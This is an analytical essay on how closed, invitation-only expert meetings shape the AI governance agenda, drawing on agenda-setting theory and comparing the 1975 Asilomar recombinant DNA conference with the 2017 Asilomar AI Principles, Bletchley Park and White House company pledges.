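# Closed Expert Meetings and the Setting of the AI Governance Agenda

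## What closed expert meetings are and how they can set an agenda

A closed convening is a policy meeting that only people chosen by the organiser may attend. Many such meetings still produce a public text, and some hosts also publish the guest list. AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Several of its best-known texts began in closed convenings, including a set of principles from 2017, an international declaration from 2023 and two rounds of company pledges to the White House.

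Defenders of these meetings think that a small invited group can speak frankly and finish a text. Critics object that the public is excluded. They also object that AI companies take part and use their access to shape the rules in their own interests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Very few of these meetings could make law, so the dispute is mostly about which problems and remedies reach lawmakers.

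### Four kinds of meeting

The meetings differ mainly in who hosts them and in what the people in the room are able to promise.

Some closed expert meetings are conferences run by a non-profit. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, describes its events as "invite-only conferences" in *Asilomar AI Principles* and traces the 2017 principles to one of them. Neither the institute nor most of its guests hold public office, so the principles' standing depends on their signatures.

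A government summit has ministers in it, and ministers can commit their governments politically if not legally. The UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the main example. Its organisers also invited companies, researchers and civil society, a term for organisations outside government and business such as rights groups, charities and trade unions. (Official guest lists often count universities and research institutes under the same heading, which makes the numbers look better than they are.)

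At a roundtable of officials and companies, the companies make promises to the government. President Trump held one in September 2026, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the executives who came. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the meeting produced a voluntary accord. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

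Finally, there are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, which diplomats call "track II". The participants can report what they hear to their governments, but they cannot commit anyone to anything. R. David Edelman, the guest in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), had by then spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security. In official talks, participants speak for their states, so they have to be more careful about what they say. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of official talks on AI safety.

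### What it means to set an agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and options get considered. It is separate from influence over the final decision, and a group can have either without the other. Governments don't have time to address every problem they face, so an issue first has to get their attention. Many issues that get attention still never become policy. Much of Signé's (2026) long review of the research, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, is about this gap.

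The classic statement of this idea comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". If a council asks residents only whether a new bypass should run north or south of the town, people who want no bypass can vote, but not for the outcome they want. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, contrasted politics with a college debate, where both teams accept the motion in advance. In politics, opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever decides that is much closer to winning.

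In the same address, Schattschneider argued that if Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes, no matter what Harry does. This applies directly to guest lists, because a person who can keep Harry out has some control over how the quarrel ends. Schattschneider went further and argued that someone who confines a conflict narrowly enough can know the outcome beforehand.

This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone did something wrong. Schattschneider presented it as a way of looking at politics and said that such things cannot be proved. He also thought selection was unavoidable, because a modern society has billions of potential conflicts and every institution lets in a few and keeps out the rest. Every meeting leaves things off its agenda, so pointing out an omission shows very little. A critic also needs to show that the omission mattered and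 that different guests would probably have prevented it.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz studied issues that never come up for a decision. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) starts from a puzzle about American towns, where sociologists kept finding power in a few hands while political scientists kept finding it widely spread. A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) complained that many researchers looked for power only where somebody was making a decision. They had missed nondecision-making, the practice of "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by influencing a community's values, myths and procedures. For example, if the council of a town with one large factory has never voted on smoke, its minutes will show no dispute about smoke and no losers.

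Nondecisions are hard to study because they concern things that did not happen. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept was suggestive but that nobody had made it into a usable tool. In particular, it did not distinguish between someone covertly suppressing an issue and the general bias of the system doing so without anyone intending it. The same problem arises with closed meetings, since an organiser who strikes labour rights from the programme and one who never thought to contact a trade union produce the same programme. But a meeting is easier to study than a town because it has a guest list, a statement of scope and sometimes a series of drafts, so an outsider can occasionally find the point at which an issue dropped out.

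Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" only where one party gives way because it fears a sanction, and "influence" where no sanction is involved. A conference host has few sanctions beyond not inviting someone back, so by these definitions organisers mostly have influence.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the standard work on agenda setting, John Kingdon asked why an idea that has been around for years is suddenly taken up. He argued that three streams run through government more or less independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Suppose a city engineer has had a plan for a pedestrian crossing since 2019, and a car hits a child at the junction a month before an election. For a few weeks the problem, the plan and the political motive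 coincide, and the council builds the crossing. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and he called people like the engineer, if they push for the plan, policy entrepreneurs.

On this account, solutions often exist before the problems they end up attached to. Participants drift in and out of decisions with their "pet problems and solutions", as Kingdon put it in a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reprints. The organiser of a closed meeting can bring the streams together deliberately by picking people who care about a certain problem, adding people with proposals, seating them next to officials, and choosing the date.

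Johannesson and Qvist (2020), as summarised by Signé, found that policy entrepreneurs shape the process before a decision in three ways. They control who takes part in order to neutralise opponents, they divide up attention so that few people scrutinise the contested parts, and they move in small steps so that decision-makers commit before the whole change is visible. These tactics work best where the arrangements are temporary, the process is exceptional and the entrepreneur helps design it. A one-off summit or roundtable fits that description fairly well, so the tactics are possible there, but whether anyone used them has to be established case by case.

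Kingdon's scheme is extremely popular but quite loose. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles citing it between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 of the abstracts stated that the article applied it. They also quote an earlier review which found that people who use the scheme share its terms but not their definitions. It seems safest to treat the scheme as a list of things to look for.

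Issues can also reach the agenda without closed meetings. Signé cites a study of social media and the US Congress in which Schiff (2024) found that politicians' attention to AI followed the public's on economic issues but not on ethical ones. Large technology companies can also influence the agenda through lobbying and research funding, and could still do so if there were no summits.

### Where an organiser can shape the result

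At five points between the idea for a meeting and the text it produces, the organiser has a choice that others mostly do not.

1. The invitation. This is Harry again. It settles which problems have someone in the room to raise them, and it comes so early that people who were never asked may not learn of the meeting until it is over.
2. The scope and the background papers. The UK Government, in *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, published five objectives before anyone arrived at Bletchley Park. Three of them named frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A guest who thought that the urgent matter was simple software deciding welfare claims would have had to argue for a change of subject first. Background papers do similar work more quietly. Participants in a dialogue of 23 July 2026 received beforehand the briefing guide that became Brookings' *A summer of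 AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and a reader can guess from the title alone which way the conversation would lean.
3. The first draft. Drafting control is the power to write the first text and to decide which amendments enter it. A sentence already in the draft stays unless someone objects. A sentence that is missing needs an advocate, time, and usually allies.
4. The adoption rule, by which a text counts as agreed. It might be a simple majority, unanimity, or support from 90% of participants. High thresholds sound demanding, and they do remove contested sentences, but they depend heavily on the invitation. Suppose that 100 people in a room support a principle and the bar is 90%. With eleven opponents present, support stands at 100 out of 111, just over 90%, and the principle passes. A twelfth opponent sinks it. One more name on the guest list can therefore decide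 the matter, and a near-unanimous vote says little until one knows how the organiser chose the voters.
5. What the host publishes. The choices run from a full transcript to nothing at all. A common arrangement is to publish the final text but not the drafts, the votes or the arguments, and then outsiders can see what the meeting agreed but have no way to see what it turned down.

These points matter more in some kinds of meeting than in others. A ministry with its own lawyers can dispute a draft for weeks, while an academic who flies in for a weekend generally can't.

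### The Chatham House Rule

Many closed meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which comes from Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, to limit what can be made public. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. The rule dates from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the research institute Resources for the Future.

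The Chatham House Rule lets participants report what was said but not identify who said it, though people often mistake it for a promise of secrecy. A participant may write that someone at the meeting wanted governments to license large AI models, but not that an executive of a particular company wanted this. Any group may adopt the Rule for all or part of a meeting, as long as it agrees to do so in advance. Chatham House normally holds its events on the record and uses the Rule occasionally. When the Rule seems too loose, it holds a session off the record.

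The ban on naming affiliations matters most for the argument about AI. It lets an official or an employee suggest an idea that their institution has not approved. It also prevents a reader who learns that "participants favoured light regulation" from finding out whether those participants worked for regulators or for the companies they regulate.

### The main cases

Most of the argument is about six meetings or series of meetings. The table counts companies for the two at the White House because the published lists are of signatories.

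| Date | Meeting | Host | Approximate attendance | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (gene splicing) | US National Academy of Sciences | 140 | Summary statement on safety rules for the research |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference on beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Over 100 | Asilomar AI Principles |
| July 2023 | White House meeting with AI companies | Biden administration | 7 companies | Voluntary commitments |
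| September to December 2023 | US Senate AI Insight Forums | Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues | 150, over nine sessions | Policy roadmap of May 2024 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | UK Government | 150 | Bletchley Declaration |
| September 2026 | White House meeting with AI companies | Trump administration | 6 companies | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

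### Where defenders and critics part

Neither side denies that organisers select. They disagree about what the selection does, and the disagreement comes down to four questions.

Critics think the guest list largely determines which risks a meeting covers. A defender can reply that the host chose the subject beforehand and that inviting more people would have changed little.

A long list of eminent names on a meeting's text is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks if a few organisers wrote the text and the guests approved it, and stronger evidence if the guests rewrote it themselves.

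Defenders and critics both have an interest in saying that the meetings changed what governments did, since influence would make the meetings worthwhile to one side and dangerous to the other. But it is quite possible that governments were already heading the same way.

The usual argument is that closing a meeting makes discussion franker but reduces accountability. A host can also close only part of a meeting, for instance by publishing the drafts and withholding the names, so frankness and accountability may not trade off as directly as is often assumed.

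## The case for small, closed meetings

Most defences of closed meetings on AI are practical. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds its invitation-only conferences "to improve coordination and collective thinking on the future of AI", and believes that experts from industry and academia understand more after meeting one another. This is a plausible reason to hold a meeting, but it doesn't explain why the meeting should be closed. The usual reasons for closing one are expertise, candour, speed and attendance.

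Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's founders, told Gizmodo after the 2017 conference that the organisers wanted a diverse group but also wanted "to ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers". Developers know what a system can do before anyone outside the company has used it, and they have some idea of what they will build next. People who write a rule without that knowledge may forbid something harmless or overlook what matters. This is a reason to include developers, but it justifies keeping other people out only if places are limited or experts get less done when they have to explain the basics.

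One argument for closed meetings is that people can speak candidly with less risk to themselves or their employers. Suppose an engineer knows that a safety test her company relies on doesn't work. If she says so at a public hearing, she gives rivals a talking point and may give a plaintiff's lawyer evidence, so she will probably keep quiet. In a closed meeting under the Chatham House Rule she can say it, and an engineer from another company that uses the same test can then fix it.

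Small groups also find it easier to agree on a text. A group of ten has 45 pairs of people who might disagree over a sentence, while a group of 150 has 11,175. Quick agreement matters most to those who want rules in place before the industry's habits become established. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended the 2017 conference, told Gizmodo that it made sense "to establish some norms early on" rather than let the market shape AI.

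Finally, some governments and firms may attend only if the host invites them privately. A ministry that will send someone to a quiet meeting may stay away from a televised one, particularly if a rival state is coming. This may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, because only the invited party knows what it would have done on other terms. Organisers who have to defend a guest list, as Matt Clifford did for Bletchley Park, can rarely publish the refusals that would prove this.

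### The Asilomar conference of 1975

Defenders of such meetings usually cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as one that worked. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls it "near-mythic" and notes that people still hold it up as a model. FLI met at the same place in 2017, a deliberate choice according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites the conference as evidence that risky research can go ahead under careful controls. In what people now call the Asilomar model, scientists identify a risk in their own field, meet by invitation and propose the rules.

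The controversy over recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the work at a summer workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recounts the episode. Pollack worried that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and take tumour genes with it. Mertz did not want to be someone who "created a monster that killed a million people", according to the magazine Distillations. Berg asked other scientists, could not rule out the danger, and put the experiment on hold.

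In the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms, so the question now concerned far more than one laboratory. The scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess them.

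*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed this moratorium, although nobody could enforce it and many scientists disliked it. The committee probably helped by not asking for too much. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, later explained that they had worded the request about one class of experiments weakly because they expected more resistance to a strong one. His remark appears in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what people worried about AI can learn from the episode. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

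The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Dworkin, a law professor who spoke there, counted 82 American scientists, 52 foreign scientists and six organisers, for a total of 140, plus four lawyers and 16 journalists (*Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, 1978). Merck, General Electric and Searle sent scientists, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The most vocal scientific opponents of the research stayed away and sent an open letter calling for the public to take part directly.

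For three days the participants talked almost entirely about biology. When someone in the audience raised public policy, the people running the session ignored the question or ruled it out of order. The participants had to match precautions to dangers that nobody had measured, and they settled on containment. This could be physical, keeping an organism inside the laboratory, or biological, using an organism too feeble to survive outside it. Sydney Brenner brought the idea of biological containment to the meeting, and Berg thought it won over a lot of people because scientists could start designing such an organism immediately. The final recommendations set out four levels of precaution for different experiments, and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

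The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. Any lawyer would have thought this obvious, but the audience found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". The organisers then spent most of the night finishing their statement. They handed out the 2,500-word text at 8:30 the next morning and opened the discussion at 9:00. They had to finish by noon, which would have given each of the 140 scientists about 77 seconds if all had spoken.

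Grace reports that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote and present the statement as their own, but the participants insisted on voting. They voted on each provision separately, then adopted the whole statement by an overwhelming majority. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, who complained that the organisers were railroading the group, voted against it, as did James Watson and Stanley Cohen. The meeting was quick, though the noon deadline may have had as much to do with that as the size of the group.

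The organisers revised the statement and sent it in May 1975 to the NIH, which issued its research guidelines in July 1976. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 meant a whole laboratory under negative air pressure, and P4 meant airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weakened that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required scientists to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety came in, and by 1995 most of these experiments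 were unregulated.

### Why Berg thought it worked

Berg gave several reasons over the years, but secrecy was not one of them. In an interview with Grace, Berg credited the programme, which kept people interested by mixing new science with discussion of risk, and the lawyers, who convinced doubters that they had to recommend something before going home. Berg and Baltimore both stressed that the organisers had kept to questions scientists could answer. Berg thought conferences on embryonic stem cells made no progress because participants disagreed about when life begins, which no experiment could settle.

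Berg also gave credit to the journalists. They made up more than a tenth of those attending and could ask questions and join the evening conversations. The only condition was that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Berg did not want the public to see "a secretive meeting of scientists". The conference was still closed, but much more open than a meeting under the Chatham House Rule.

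Asilomar offers only a little support for the claim that closed meetings encourage candour. Brenner recalled that the participants agreed to switch off the official tape recorder so that people could speak freely. They then voted on whether the journalists should switch off theirs, and Brenner was the only one in favour. Grace cites a historian who drew on Cohen and Boyer's recollections and suggested that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to say what they thought. Even without an outside audience, scientists may hold back in front of colleagues who might review their next grant application.

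In a 2004 essay, which the biology blog Sandwalk (2007) quotes, Berg put the public's trust first among the things the scientists had gained. Berg and Singer likewise thought that scientists had benefited from being forthright, and noted that the country had avoided restrictive legislation. This doesn't fit the order of events very well, since Fredrickson describes half a decade of hearings, draft bills and attempts to get court injunctions after the conference. Trust may have helped, but Berg later gave an explanation in which money mattered more. In a 2011 interview that Grace quotes, he said he was "cynical enough" to think that Congress lost interest in a ban when Genentech, an early biotechnology company, sold shares and the technology began to look profitable.

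It is also hard to say whether the rules prevented any harm. Berg and Singer point to millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. But the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, as Grace concludes, so laboratories would probably have had much the same record without the rules. The clearest benefit was that many biochemists who had moved into the field without learning how to handle germs had to learn after Asilomar.

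### How well the analogy carries over to AI

Defenders can still say that a group of experts paused their own work and held a meeting that led to workable national rules 17 months later. Whether AI developers could do the same depends partly on conditions that had little to do with the meeting.

One of them is money. Most of the scientists in 1975 worked in universities or non-profit laboratories on public grants. The NIH provided more than 90% of the research money, Baltimore told Grace, and it made the guidelines a condition of funding. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose the laboratory's funding. AI companies that pay for their own research don't depend on such grants.

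*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which cites 1975 as a precedent for self-regulation, proposes computing power as the point of control. AI systems that do research autonomously need a great deal of it, so whoever supplies it can attach conditions. That might work, but someone would have to build the control system, whereas in 1975 the NIH was already handing out the grants. The same paper notes that algorithms and data are easy to copy once they exist. A copied model will not die out on its own, as an escaped weakened bacterium probably would.

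The risk in 1975 was also narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions, because time was short and the applications seemed remote. The remaining question was mainly whether an organism could escape and make people ill, which scientists could test. AI meetings tend to take on much more. The 2017 conference covered topics from research culture to superintelligence, and Lin told Gizmodo that people there talked a lot about aligning AI with human values, with "little discussion of what these human values are". By Berg's standard, that is closer to the stem-cell debate than to recombinant DNA. A defender of closed meetings could reasonably respond by holding narrower ones, for instance on how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The analogy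 with 1975 is much better for those meetings.

The size of the field also matters. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003, in a passage Grace quotes, that a voluntary consensus had become far harder to reach because there were more scientists and more competition among them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. The conditions that made self-governance more likely included a small field, obvious risks and a government that looked ready to step in. Few companies build frontier AI, so defenders of closed meetings have a fair case on size. Competition is the bigger problem, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

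### Berg's warning about company scientists

Berg drew a lesson from 1975 that is at odds with many AI meetings. In a 2008 *Nature* article quoted by Grace, Berg urged scientists from publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the wider public on regulation as early as possible. Once company scientists dominate the research, Berg warned, "it will simply be too late". Quartz pointed out that most AI scientists work for private companies. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that many of the 1975 organisers attended a reunion in 2000 that judged the original model out of date, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

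One reply is that commercial interests were already present in 1975. Several companies had scientists at the conference, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes in the research that led to it. The participants still recommended strict rules. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Berg told Grace that companies conformed more closely than almost any university, because they feared pickets outside their plants and could afford secure buildings.

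This is only limited help. By Berg's account, companies were then far behind the universities and had few scientists who could use the technology at all, so the rules probably did little to hold them back. A leading AI company, by contrast, may give up its lead if it accepts a limit.

Defenders have a stronger argument if they accept Berg's warning but dispute what follows from it. If company scientists dominate the research, they are also the people who know what the systems can do, and officials who meet without them will write worse rules. The warning can then be read as a reason to invite the companies but limit their control over the drafting and have a regulator back the text. The lawyers' evening is some evidence that outside pressure works on experts. Scientists who had been ready to carry on as before became willing to accept restrictions once they heard about liability, and injured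 people can sue companies too.

### Usefulness and legitimacy

Expertise, candour, speed and attendance all affect whether closing a meeting is useful, but none of them shows that it is legitimate. Legitimacy means that the people who must live with the result have good reason to accept the authority of those who decided it. An engineer knows better than the residents of a valley how likely a dam is to fail, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much risk the residents should have to bear.

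The organisers of Asilomar had halted their own research and invited both the press and their opponents, and Dworkin refused to call the conference a moral failure. But Dworkin still thought scientists should not govern science. How much risk to accept is a social decision, and scientists who set their own rules can't rebut a charge of self-interest even when it is false.

A defender can reply that the scientists at Asilomar only gave advice. The NIH wrote the guidelines and could have rejected the conference's recommendations, so the legitimacy of the rules did not have to come from who was invited. This reply is good where a public body reconsiders the text, but much weaker where companies adopt it directly. Even when a public body does reconsider the text, the meeting can narrow the options it considers. The option of not doing the research at all never came up at Asilomar, according to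 Dworkin, and the advice that reached the NIH was about how to do it safely.

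## The case that they shut out the public

Dworkin's complaint about the missing option is part of a broader democratic objection to the Asilomar model. Deciding what counts as the problem is political because it determines whose worries get attention, and technical experts have no special right to make that decision. If they define the problem among themselves and consult the public afterwards, people can only react to the experts' answer, even though they might have wanted to ask a different question.

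Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, gave the example of self-driving cars in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Engineers and philosophers like to discuss the trolley problem, which for a driverless car means choosing whom to hit when it can't avoid a crash. The problem suits engineers because they can treat it as a job for an algorithm. Stilgoe thought the more important question was what kind of world the cars would create, and people in a crowded European city may well answer it differently from engineers in Arizona.

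The objection doesn't assume that the public understands biology or software better than the experts do. But it is easily overstated, because other people often can't see a new risk until an expert points it out, as the biologists did in the 1970s. Experts therefore have a good claim to put problems on the agenda, but a much weaker claim to keep other people's problems off it.

### From Senator Kennedy to the gene-editing summit

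People were asking for a say before the 1975 conference began. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that Kenneth Quade, of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Paul Berg that February, reminding him of earlier warnings that the public should start discussing the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. Opponents who did not attend sent the conference an open letter. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) identifies them as Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists.

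Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." He sponsored a bill for a federal commission on biology, similar to the ones that regulated atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the bill died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other. The scientists had wanted to avoid such intervention. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as later writing that they had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

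Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha quote Kennedy's remark in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology that urged the organisers of a summit on human gene editing not to copy Asilomar. They argue that scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best, so everyone else has to defer to them. When somebody later raises a larger question, the scientists conclude that the public has misunderstood the science. Jasanoff and her colleagues think that conclusion is usually wrong. They say studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that opponents understood the technology well enough and had different ideas about how to live with it.

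The critics' main evidence is the fight over genetically modified crops. The 1975 conference considered laboratory accidents but not the deliberate release of modified organisms, which the scientists felt unable to assess. It also left out patents and the effects on farmers, and nobody came from the developing world. All of these issues returned later, with boycotts, wrecked research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a similar argument, made in an editorial that year by Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan. Countries in the Global South saw different problems in the technology, and some banned or suspended parts of it, while Western scientists dismissed their concerns.

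This is good evidence that the omissions mattered, but weaker evidence that inviting different people would have prevented the later disputes over genetically modified food. A farmer or an ecologist at the conference would probably have asked about crops. However, the big disputes came in the 1990s, and governments had many chances to raise the subject before then.

It is easier to test whether ordinary people could have handled the science, because one city asked its residents to assess it. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted such research for three months and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable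 doubt". In January 1977 the board recommended going further than the NIH guidelines, for instance by monitoring the health of laboratory workers. The council adopted the recommendations and banned P4 work.

The scientists had some reason to fear this. David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. But the rules didn't drive the industry away. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its executives preferred Cambridge partly because the argument there was over, while the neighbouring towns might still object. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own. The Cambridge case supports the critics' view that lay people can weigh a technical risk, but it also suggests that the public can do more when it arrives late than the critics claim.

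Hurlbut argued in 2025 that self-regulation wins acquiescence in the short run but eventually produces "reactive distrust". Biogen encountered distrust when someone there accidentally set off a fire alarm and, Scheffler reports, the fire department would not enter the building for fear of what the laboratories contained. It is hard to say how much of that fear came from the way scientists had organised Asilomar, since bacteria with foreign DNA might have frightened people anyway.

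The critics did change at least one meeting. Finneran (2019), in *Governance and the Human Genome*, writes that the organisers of the gene-editing summit responded to the criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*. They invited speakers from many disciplines and countries, opened the doors to the public and broadcast the event online. Jasanoff and colleagues had asked for more, since people watching a webcast don't choose which questions the meeting discusses.

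### The return to Asilomar in 2000

Some of the people who ran the 1975 conference had come to doubt the model long before the summit. Alexander Capron, a lawyer and one of the few non-scientists there, brought many of them back to Asilomar in February 2000, along with social scientists, historians, ethicists and government officials. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, put the attendance at 50.

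Commercial conflicts of interest were only one reason the participants judged the original model out of date. Blue and Hogan report that opinion on biotechnology had also become so polarised that consensus was difficult or impossible. They add that the dispute over modified food had shown that promising containment did not answer people's commercial, ethical and social objections. In a 2015 article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), Capron argued that nobody could repeat the narrow focus on safety that Berg counted as a strength, because basic research now led almost directly to medical use. Capron also thought that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested to handle the wider issues.

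The worry about money concerned specific events in gene therapy. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. The institute that ran the experiment got part of its funding from a company its director had founded. Medical centres then reported 691 serious adverse effects in gene therapy experiments to the NIH, and a congressman's review found that they had reported only 39 on time. Donald Fredrickson, the former NIH director, told the meeting's participants that entrepreneurs were calling unfavourable results "proprietary" to keep them secret.

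It matters that these doubts came from people with a reputation to protect. But the meeting issued no formal statement, so its verdict is only what the organiser and the reporters concluded from three days of talk. The meeting was also closed. Davatelis (1999) had called for a new Asilomar that included the lay public, and was only "somewhat heartened" by the plans because this one looked like another "invitational gathering".

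### Stilgoe and Maynard on the AI principles

FLI revived the model for AI in January 2017. The following month Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who directs a laboratory on risk and innovation at Arizona State University, criticized the Asilomar AI principles in the Guardian. They explained their reasoning that November on FLI's own podcast.

Maynard argued that organisations tend to define risk in whatever way suits their plans. For example, a company can truthfully call a drug low-risk if it has few side effects, even if only the very rich can afford it, because the company has defined risk as side effects and left out the price. Stilgoe thought that scientists who meet to assess a danger do something similar by framing it so that the solution is technical. Stilgoe noticed that the solution proposed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was usually "more AI not less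 AI", and that it came from engineers rather than politicians. Both thought that speculative, long-term risks were getting too much attention and nearer ones, such as algorithmic bias, too little.

Maynard also described conversations with technologists who were worried about AI but afraid to tell the public, in case people stopped their research. Berg had a very similar fear in 1975. Maynard's practical answer was that people find out anyway, and are angrier if someone has hidden the danger from them. But Maynard also thought that the public usually doesn't care about new technologies, and that modified organisms were an exception. If so, a company often risks little by leaving the public out, and the critics have to rely more on the argument from principle.

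### Blue and Hogan's claims

Blue and Hogan made the most detailed democratic case against the 2017 conference. They claim that it promoted longtermist beliefs, restricted public engagement and strengthened the industry's control over AI governance.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the people of the distant future, above all from catastrophe, should be a priority today. Blue and Hogan argue that the conference promoted it by dwelling on threats to humanity's survival when researchers had already documented discrimination, surveillance and other harms from existing systems. Some of their evidence is sound. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, both well-known promoters of longtermism by their account, spoke at the conference, and one of the three headings in the principles is about long-term issues. But other principles concern privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons,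 none of which is a distant worry. Blue and Hogan object that the privacy principle covers data people generate but not data others collect about them, and that the one on shared benefits doesn't explain how anyone would share them in an unequal world. These complaints are reasonable, but they also show that the principles did address present harms, if badly.

The conference programme is also more mixed than the paper suggests. Blue and Hogan say that much of it concerned the inevitability of superintelligence and ways to circumvent regulation. Yet one session they quote asked how to automate work without leaving people short of income or purpose. Another asked how to make laws and treaties "more fair, ethical, and efficient", which is not obviously a way to circumvent regulation. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists, since extinction would kill everyone now alive.

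The claim about public engagement holds up best. FLI chose the guests, and people outside had no chance to shape the agenda or the discussion. Some of the supporting details are shakier. Blue and Hogan put the attendance at over 1,000, while other accounts give between 100 and 150, so the paper probably has a zero too many. (The error works against them, since a meeting of 1,000 would have been a good deal less exclusive.)

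The paper also names six prominent critics of AI as conspicuously absent, among them Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. Their absence doesn't show that anyone rejected their views. FLI may have left them out, or they may have declined, and the paper doesn't establish which. It also lists the Distributed AI Research Institute among the absent. Gebru founded the institute in 2021, so it could have signed a later FLI letter, but it didn't exist at the time of the conference.

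Critics need evidence that nobody else raised the issues that absent people would have raised. They don't need to prove that anyone was rejected, because on Schattschneider's account a person's absence changes a conflict whatever the reason for it. Blue and Hogan quote the session descriptions but not what the speakers said. The talks are online, so someone could check whether the speakers raised those issues.

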